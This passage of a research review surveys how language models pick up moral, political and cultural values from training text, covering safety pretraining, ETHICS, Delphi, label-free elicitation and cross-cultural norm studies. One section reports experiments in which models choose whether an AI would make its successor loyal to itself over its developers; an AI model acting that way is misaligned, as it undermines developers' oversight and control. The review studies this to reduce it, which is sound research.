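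Similarly, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models correctly give impossible events a low probability, because such events hardly ever appear in training text. Models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because people write at length about unusual events and take usual ones for granted.

People probably write about values in the same way. Whether abortion should be legal, or whether it is rude to recline an aeroplane seat, fills thousands of pages, but hardly anyone writes that you shouldn't push strangers into canals. A norm that everyone accepts can therefore be one of the rarest in text, and counting explicit statements would make it seem that few people hold it.

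Even when people rarely state a norm, they write about serious breaches of it and usually condemn them, so a model can learn the norm from text that never states it. If someone pushes a stranger into a canal, for example, a newspaper reports it, a court sentences the offender, and witnesses say how shocked they were. Models are most likely to miss norms so minor that people write about neither the rule nor the breach, such as how close to stand to a stranger at a bus stop. Many of the everyday norms in a survey of 90 societies may be of this kind.

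Larger models seem less affected by reporting bias. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerate the bias in their training text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM and GPT-3, then among the largest models, on the typical colours of objects. Both overcame some of the bias, which suggests that they were not just repeating the colour words that most often appear next to an object's name.

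Moral reasoning shows a hint of the same pattern. In a case study, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched OLMo-2 32B's answers to moral questions with passages in its training text. The matches were concentrated in the model's reasoning and explanations, with fewer in its final verdicts, so the model doesn't seem to depend on ready-made verdicts in that text. Most of the closest documents came from the same general web collection for both originally English questions (67%) and originally Chinese ones (70%), so a question's cultural origin made little difference to the kind of text the answer matched.

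### Counting opinions in open training data

Researchers have begun to count values in training text, starting with politics, where people state their opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about a million documents from four open pretraining datasets and used language models to classify them. Only about 5% took a recognisable political side. There were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. In two post-training datasets for Olmo 3, a smaller share of documents was political, but the imbalance was greater, at 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1.

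The team also scored the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the dataset's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. They then measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting guides. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model and its training data averaged 0.88. It was already 0.92 between the base version of Olmo 3 and its main pretraining data, and post-training hardly raised it. For Pythia, an older base model that often gave invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

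These correlations are less informative than they look. Each is calculated from only eight issues. The stances in the different pretraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) applies a similar method to 32 US Supreme Court cases. It retrieves documents about each case from five open datasets by keyword and has a language model score their stance from 1 to 5. Ceron and colleagues cite it as also finding a strong correlation between models and training data. Outsiders cannot do this analysis for Llama or Gemma, whose value leanings differ, because their makers have not published the pretraining text.

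Both counts cover contested questions, which are easy to find because of reporting bias. Counting uncontested norms would require a classifier that recognises a norm from a character's embarrassment or a neighbour's complaint. A good first step would be to count passages about each moral foundation, which could show whether frequency explains why authority stood out more than loyalty in the typical base model that Yu and colleagues probed.

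### Changing the pretraining text

The most convincing way to find out how text affects a model's values is to change the text and pretrain again. This is expensive, so early experiments used tiny models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence based on its score. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but also learned to distinguish them from the rest. Text the model wrote after a "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Adding the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training worked less well. The team did not train these models further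 to become assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in toxicity would have survived that step.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones. For example, a page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into essays of moral education. In effect, the new text states openly what is wrong with the harm shown in the original pages.

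All the models then had the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterwards they all seemed about equally safe. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them further on harmless school mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
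| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages and steering generation away from text likely to lead to a marker reduced the figure to 8.4%. Removing harmful text altogether made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse. In the paper's figures, the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the moral education by 5.1, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. The refusals also gave the model practice for the test, which measures whether it refuses.

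### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied only the training text about AI. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then asked each model which of two options an AI assistant would choose in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. Some scenarios had no matching synthetic documents.

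| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, scenarios with matching documents | Bad option chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The test scenarios that had matching training documents had many of them, about 2,800 each. But the good behaviour, unlike the bad, carried over to the other scenarios, so the model had not just memorised answers.

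Post-training on 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove. Adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them from the start. After post-training, and without the prompt, the model given them late chose the bad option 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model given them throughout.

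Filtering helped here but hurt in the experiment by Maini and colleagues, likely in part because the two teams removed different things. Maini and colleagues removed examples of harm, which a model needs to recognise it, while Tice and colleagues removed stories about how AI systems behave, which a model can use to guess what an AI assistant would do. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model may have represented honesty and loyalty well but predicted that an AI would lack them. If so, the added documents changed the model's default tendency and taught it little about the values themselves.

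Tice and colleagues used small models and a multiple-choice test, and pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat each run. They also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use.

### Describing a rule and showing it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much later training the effects of such documents can withstand. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. They continued the pretraining of several base models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, on documents describing clerks who follow a charter of fairness. They trained other copies on documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice.

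When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. But when the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model's responses still showed knowledge of both principles and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

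Documents that showed clerks applying a rule also worked better than documents that only described it. The team left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning, so the models could learn them only from the documents. When the documents included worked examples, the largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. When the team replaced the examples with the same amount of description, much of the improvement disappeared. Reporting bias may therefore matter less than one would expect from counting explicit statements, because ordinary text shows people following norms far more often than it states them.

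The charter is fictional, and most of the results come from a single run. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in 2026 that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, but Anthropic researchers found that documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on new tasks and that this improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues' own result was weak when they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Some of their models quoted the charter word for word while reasoning about an assignment but still hired the cheapest crew.

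## Moral judgements: what needs no labels and what stays hard

In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues got base models smaller than GPT-3 to label moral statements with at least 81% accuracy, without any human labels. Five years earlier, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 judged everyday situations correctly only 60.2% of the time, and concluded that models need explicit moral teaching. Part of the difference comes from better models, and part from how each team put its questions. Both tests measure moral verdicts, whereas the probes for moral foundations mostly detect what kind of concern a text raises.

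### The case for explicit teaching

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They assembled it from existing datasets, in which crowdworkers had judged acts such as running a blender at five in the morning, and added new items by reversing old ones. For example, they changed the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings to say that it is rude, and Delphi had to agree with the original and disagree with the reversed version.

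When people rated the models' written answers on new items, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 82.8% of the time with 30 examples in its prompt. On the choice between two categories alone, Delphi averaged 96%, while GPT-3 averaged 60.2% with no examples, about 71% with three and about 76% with 30.

Thirty examples are too few to teach everyday morality, so most of GPT-3's improvement probably came from learning what the task was. The remaining 20 points may reflect moral distinctions that GPT-3 did not represent, the conventions of the Norm Bank, or both. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises the collection for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi calls it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule. A model that rated both acts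 morally neutral would lose points.

Even Delphi may not have needed most of its labels. A smaller version learned quickly from 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, though more data still improved it. The kind of example also mattered, since training on a random 1% of the data worked better than training on the 7% that had no added context. The random sample included situations with context, such as ignoring a friend's phone call during working hours.

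### The ETHICS benchmark

A year before Delphi, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples. Its five parts cover justice, virtue, duties (deontology), well-being (utilitarianism) and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded scenarios with low agreement.

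The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. It also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

The first results seemed to support explicit teaching too. GPT-3 got 73.3% of the commonsense items right with a few examples in the prompt. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled items, got 90.4%.

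### Moral verdicts without labels

Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM, which searches for the labels that a base model can best predict from one another. They ran it on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Their first test used 2,024 yes-or-no statements from the Norm Bank, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When they asked the models directly, Llama 8B did barely better than chance and the 70B version scored about 75%. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models. The post-trained versions of these models were less accurate than ICM, even with many labelled examples in the prompt.

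The second test used 1,024 items from each part of ETHICS except virtue. Accuracy rose everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Asked directly | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | below 80% | 94% |
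| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Mistral's 96% on commonsense items is almost suspiciously high. Hendrycks and colleagues had annotators in India label the commonsense test, and their labels matched the official answers 93.9% of the time. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so some of the answers may have been in Mistral's pretraining data, and Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for this. They also don't explain which items the search treated as contradicting each other. The consistency check in the original TruthfulQA experiment relied on the correct answers, and a check on ETHICS could do the same because the dataset contains many matched sets. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers write claims about what people deserve in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable.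 A check that used this even split would give the search part of the answer.

ICM's labels also compared well with human labels as training data. On the Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better after fine-tuning on ICM's labels than on human labels, and on ETHICS the two were about equal on most tasks. However, according to the paper's description of its methods, post-trained models were fine-tuned on the human labels and base models on ICM's, so the comparison varies both the labels and the type of model. There were also at most about two thousand human labels. Delphi, after training on nearly 400,000 yes-or-no statements from the Norm Bank, chose the right category for 98% of new ones. A base model can apparently do without the first couple of thousand labels, but hundreds of thousands may still add something, even if that is only the habits of the people who wrote them.

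In a larger experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and trained a reward model on them. They used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples, then trained a final reward model on all of them. It judged 71 to 75% of new items correctly, which they describe as close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. Yet the assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with an assistant trained on human labels. It is unclear why a reward model that was no more accurate would produce a clearly better assistant, and the paper does not identify the judge of these comparisons.

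### Why the utilitarian items lag

Alizadeh and colleagues explain the weak utilitarian results by saying that it is hard to weigh trade-offs and add up consequences for several people. The test items hardly require this, although utilitarianism as a theory does. Hendrycks and colleagues had crowdworkers write two scenarios and rank them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, from the perspective of a typical American.

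In Alizadeh and colleagues' sample item, the narrator spends the afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In statement A, the brother giggles and beams every time the narrator catches him. In statement B, the game tires him out so much that he naps without whining. The model only has to predict which afternoon most people would enjoy more, though a tired older sibling might well prefer the second. It doesn't have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

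The wording of the prompt makes the item harder still. The opening question is which statement is "more useful", but the model must then judge the claim that A is "more pleasant" than B. The nap is arguably the more useful outcome and the giggling the more pleasant one. If all the utilitarian items had this wording, the prompts described two different criteria, which is a serious handicap for a search that has no labels to show which one is meant.

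A model can also learn to rank such pairs without any grasp of total welfare. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of them correctly, but it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000 and the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than a severe car accident.

People find it harder to agree about pleasantness than about right and wrong. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, and measured how well crowdworkers agreed on its labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 for commonsense items and 0.18 for utilitarian ones. They attribute the low figure to people's differing ideas of well-being. After they removed the items that split workers, GPT-4o correctly labelled 93.4% of a sample of the remaining utilitarian items. Most of the labels that survive the filter are therefore predictable, and subjectivity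 alone would not keep a model's accuracy at 60%.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, provide a better test of the explanation based on weighing consequences. They chose 100 items from each part of ETHICS and collected new labels from three people per item. They kept utilitarian items only if the answer depended on comparing overall welfare, which comes closer to the reasoning that Alizadeh and colleagues had in mind. The best models did about as well on these items as on commonsense ones:

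| Test | Model | Commonsense | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, a few examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| ETHICS, fine-tuned | RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| JETHICS, eight examples in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | 80.4% | 67.0% |
| JETHICS, eight examples in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 59.7% |
| JETHICS, eight examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Machidon and colleagues | Gemma 12B | 91.0% | 50.5% |
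| Machidon and colleagues | Gemma 27B | 92.0% | 87.9% |
| Machidon and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.0% | 91.9% |

The lag is large in some small models and nearly absent in the strongest ones. Current models can therefore compare outcomes, at least in short everyday cases. But the JETHICS models and Claude had been through post-training, so their scores don't show how much of this ability comes from pretraining. The best evidence on that is the 76% that Llama 70B scored as a base model, with no labels and no search.

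It is less clear whether the small base models lack the distinction or only fail to pick it out. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a simple model that averages the meanings of the words in a scenario and ignores their order. With labels, it ranked 67.9% of the utilitarian pairs correctly, more than ICM did with Llama 8B or Mistral. An 8-billion-parameter model surely represents the meanings of words at least as well, which suggests that part of its shortfall comes from failing to pick out the distinction. But the word-averaging model fell to 42.6% on a harder set of pairs, chosen to remove such simple cues, so the comparison depends on which pairs Alizadeh and colleagues sampled. They could settle much of this with little effort by replacing "useful" with "pleasant for the narrator" and adding a few labelled pairs to the prompt.

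### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the four models for social bias, using a set of statements first used for Delphi. The set applies 38 statements about human rights to each of 213 groups, such as women, Muslims, homeless people and people from Norway, for a total of 8,094 items. A model fails an item if, for example, it denies that a group has the right to own property. The base models failed 11.97% of the items when asked directly, and the post-trained models failed 9.85%. ICM's labels were wrong for 4.1%.

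If the right answer to every item were "true", ICM could score well by drifting towards uniform labels, without any knowledge of rights. Only one of the test's two versions, the one about the world as it is, guards against this. Seven of its 38 statements are reversed, such as one saying that a group is held in slavery, so the right answer to these is "false". Marking everything true would fail 18.4% of the items (7/38). The reported averages seem to come from this version, so ICM's 4.1% can't be the result of marking everything true.

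In the other version, which is about what people *should* have, all 38 statements are true, so a model that always answers "true" makes no mistakes. All the models made fewer mistakes on this version. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but a tendency to agree with statements would also produce this result.

ICM has a subtler advantage even in the version with reversed statements, because the right answer never depends on the group. Once the search has labelled "women have the right to own property" as true, the most predictable label for the same statement about the other 212 groups is also "true", which is always correct. ICM rewards this predictability, whereas a model that answers each question separately has no other labels to be consistent with. The lower failure rate is therefore weak evidence that ICM brought out a belief in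 equal rights. A stricter test would add statements whose truth does depend on the group, such as that tourists, or six-year-olds, have the right to vote in national elections. A method that only gives every group the same label would get many of these wrong.

Some of the failures may not be bias. Nearly a third of the statements concern people from a particular country. If a model's output denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, it may describe their government's policy rather than judge their worth.

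### What filtering for agreement leaves out

A benchmark with one right answer per item has to leave out questions on which people are split. The judgements that remain are the ones that pretraining text is likely to express most consistently, so they are the easiest to elicit. ICM's results on commonsense items show that base models can pick out widely shared moral judgements from a short description, but we can infer little from them about how the models would handle a question on which people are split, such as euthanasia.

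ICM would label each statement true or false even if people were evenly divided on it, and its labels might match the views of a coherent minority. The benchmarks also provide little information about whose agreement they record. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that ETHICS comes without demographic information about its annotators.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected about a thousand stories on which the forum's users had disagreed. They checked whether their fine-tuned models, which had learned to predict verdicts, were less certain about these contentious stories than about clear-cut ones. Given one story of each kind, the models were less certain about the contentious one only 56 to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%, so their certainty was a poor guide to which verdicts people dispute.

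In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used the same Reddit forum and kept the disagreements between people's verdicts. They collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 individual verdicts, and had a language model rewrite each post so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of people's verdicts on an act are "acceptable" and 90% of a model's are, the difference is 0.3.

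The difference averaged 0.25 across all dilemmas for the best models, which were OpenAI's. The models came close to people where nearly everybody agreed, but the difference rose to about 0.34 where people were evenly split. A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 0.5 on an even split, and even the best models often did this, usually answering "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes the same pattern in allocating scarce resources, where models can seem to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

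The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

This narrowness seems to largely reflect which values the models favour by default. When the prompt named values that people often invoke on a given topic, the models' alignment with people improved by 64.3%, so they could evidently argue from those values. Asking the models to answer as someone of a given age and gender did not help in the same way, and for OpenAI's models it worked slightly worse than asking directly. The experiment used post-trained assistants, so it can't show whether the narrowness began in pretraining or came from later training that favoured a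 single kind of answer.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may reach the same verdict as a person but apply a different value. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose a reason for each verdict from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of the items, about as often as people agreed with each other. The models' reasons matched people's less well. When judging excuses for neglecting a duty, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while these three models most often called the case morally wrong (57.0%). The models also mentioned promises much less often than people did.

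In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people said the theft had nothing to do with the toll, but every model chose "morally wrong" as its reason. In another item, a man who sold a customer a nice truck thinks he deserves the customer's recommendation. All three people found this reasonable, but most of the models did not, perhaps because the customer had never formally agreed to recommend him.

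The study has only five annotators, all from Central Europe, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. But if the reasons do differ, verdicts on familiar cases cannot show which value a developer has elicited. Telling them apart requires cases where the two reasons lead to different verdicts. Suppose the driver in the stolen car says he can't pay cash because the booth takes only cards. A model should accept this excuse if its verdict depends on whether the excuse bears on the duty, but will reject it again if its verdict depends on the theft.

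## Cultural values: what models know about different societies

The moral benchmarks kept only questions on which most people agree. Cultural values are harder because a model must represent how societies differ and apply the right society's norm. Arnav Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein probed models for such differences in 2022. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among several studies that found mostly Western value profiles. In 2023, Ramezani and Xu tested whether English-language models captured how countries differ over contested issues such as divorce and homosexuality. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys that researchers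 still use.

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, a base model predicted the majority views of different countries, and its labels were as useful as real survey answers. In the other, four leading assistants captured little of how everyday norms differ between societies.

### Whose values a model applies by default

Durmus and colleagues gave their questions to a post-trained assistant and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose that answer. When the prompt named no country, the assistant's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Changing the language made little difference, and even when the questions were in Russian, the answers were closer to American than to Russian opinion. The amount of reinforcement learning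 from human feedback also had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which is weak evidence that the leaning came from an earlier stage of training.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight newer models with six countries. Taken together, the models were closest to the United States, whether or not the prompt named a country.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) examined this American default in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four assistants how appropriate everyday behaviours are, once for each of 90 named societies and once with no society named. In three of the four, the answers with no society named were closest to the answers for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. But when the researchers compared these default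 answers with people's survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90. The default answers are therefore close to how the assistants describe American norms, but that description is partly wrong.

Naming a country usually moves a model's answers toward the views of people there, though *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gains were uneven and that some countries remained difficult. The answers can also overshoot. Durmus and colleagues asked their assistant whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would answer. Its explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", the same share as in the United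 States, and 42% chose "morally acceptable".

This default leaning doesn't show what a model represents about other countries. To find out what it knows about Ghanaian manners, for example, researchers have to ask about Ghana in a way that brings out that knowledge.

### National majorities without human labels

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng used ICM, which searches for mutually predictable labels, to label claims about public opinion in 13 countries. They turned the possible answers to 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions into claims, such as that most people in Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B labelled the claims about each country true or false. The team then put these labelled claims into a prompt for the post-trained version, which judged new claims about the same country.

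Given only the country's name, the assistant judged 63.9% of the claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 71.7% with examples labelled by the base model, and to 71.2% with examples labelled from real surveys. In a similar test on the opinions of Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.9% with the base model's labels and to 81.0% with survey labels. Showing the format does not explain the gain, because examples that appear to be randomly labelled gave 61.4% accuracy on national opinion, slightly worse than no examples.

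The base model's labels helped as much as the survey's even though many were wrong, with accuracy ranging from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. To find out why, the team randomly changed some labels so that they were less consistent with each other but contained the same number of errors. According to the paper's text, the assistant's accuracy then fell by about eight points on both survey tests, but the detailed results give 67.0% for national opinion, a drop of about five points. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar effect with randomly scattered errors. One plausible reason is that scattered errors contradict the correct labels around them, while a coherent set describes a recognisable outlook, even if partly wrong, that the assistant can apply to new questions. If so, the examples indicate which outlook to use from those the assistant already represents.

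The results for political parties support this reading. The base model labelled about 90% of claims correctly for both Democrats and Republicans, so it seems to represent the two about equally well. But when the assistant wrote out a typical opinion, a language model acting as judge gave it 4.75 out of 5 for Democrats and only 2.80 for Republicans. Adding the base model's examples barely changed the score for Democrats but raised the one for Republicans to 3.88. Evidently the word "Republican" alone was not enough to bring out what the model represented. Independents share fewer positions, and the base model labelled only 76% of the claims about them correctly. For them, the examples brought no significant improvement on the survey questions.

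The team also tested four conversational styles, including short, factual replies and the manner of an empathetic coach. The assistant had to choose which of two replies a user with a given preference would like better. It chose correctly 78.7% of the time with the base model's labels and 79.2% with human labels. With the base model's labels, its accuracy was 97% for the empathetic style but 70% for a scholarly, nuanced one. Only 58% of the base model's labels for the scholarly style were right, little better than guessing.

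Smaller models did less well on national opinion. Only Llama 70B did as well with its own labels as with survey labels. Most of the other five models gained between half and two-thirds as much from their own labels as from survey labels. The smallest, OLMo 3 7B, did worse with its own labels than with none on three of the four tests. Most of these models could use correct examples about a country but could not produce equally good ones, which suggests that they represent less about national opinion.

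### Four labels for Nigeria

The method improved the results for Turkey and Jordan a lot, produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and made the results for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues therefore added a little human survey data for the three countries where it did worst. They took the label that was hardest for the base model to predict from the others, replaced it with the true survey answer, and ran the search again. For comparison, they also tried replacing a label chosen at random, or one for a question where the assistant's answer was uncertain.

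| Country | Label the search was least sure of | Question the assistant was unsure of | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |

The team divided the questions into four parts and ran a separate search for each, so each country's four labels came to only one per search. One true-or-false label is far too little to teach a model what Nigerians think. If the improvement is real, the label must have let the search pick out the Nigerian outlook from several coherent ones the model already represented.

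The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three countries, a small set of questions and one random seed. The figures for Nigeria also look noisy. With a randomly chosen question, 79% of the labels were right, yet the assistant that used them as examples was right only 42% of the time. Britain was also among the three weakest countries, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason the method fails.

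### Ninety societies and 150 everyday scenes

In an existing survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenes were, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scene combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society, then compared the estimates with the survey.

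They checked separately whether the assistants got the size and the pattern of the differences right. Suppose that people in three countries give singing on a bus average ratings of −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has the pattern exactly right but makes the differences only 40% of their real size. If it instead estimates 1, −1 and 0, it gets the size right but assigns the ratings to the wrong countries, and its correlation with the survey is −0.5.

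The assistants' estimated differences between societies were on average 43 to 49% of the real size, and their correlations with the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for sampling noise raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Within a single society, however, the assistants' estimates for the 150 scenes correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87. The assistants could therefore judge which behaviours people generally find more acceptable, but were poor at judging how this varies between societies.

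The underestimated size follows partly from the poor pattern. If a forecaster's information has a correlation of *r* with the truth, the estimates with the smallest squared error have

spread of the estimates = *r* × spread of the true values

GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.27, so by this rough calculation its best estimates would have made the differences about 27% of their real size, but its actual estimates made them 49%. If anything, the assistants estimated larger differences than their knowledge justified, and the low correlations are the more serious finding.

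The correlations varied greatly by behaviour, and the pattern was similar for all four assistants. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The assistants did better on behaviours that people would object to as vulgar than on those they would object to as inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this with GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it with the other three. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. This would fit what is known about reporting bias, since guidebook writers are likely to warn couples about kissing in public but have little reason to mention newspapers. The explanation is provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

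The assistants made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between development and error ranging from −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this relation disappeared once the team accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenes, so a shortage of text about poorer countries may matter less than it first appears.

About 70% of the survey's participants were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. However, the students' averages were almost the same as those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students improved its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. All four assistants now have successors, which may do better.

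### Missing knowledge or failed elicitation

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Mahbub and colleagues asked models only whether a claim about a country's majority was true. A model can answer many such questions correctly while misjudging how much countries differ. It may not need to know much about the country, because majorities in many places agree, for example, that women should have equal rights. A model that always gave the world's most common answer could get many claims right, but the paper doesn't report how such a model would score. The assistants that Eriksson and colleagues tested also did well on what societies have in common and badly only on how they differ.

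Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between following the view of a named group and reproducing how often people in that group give each answer. They point out that success at one doesn't establish success at the other. Averages can also conceal errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer an option, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the correct overall average of 50%.

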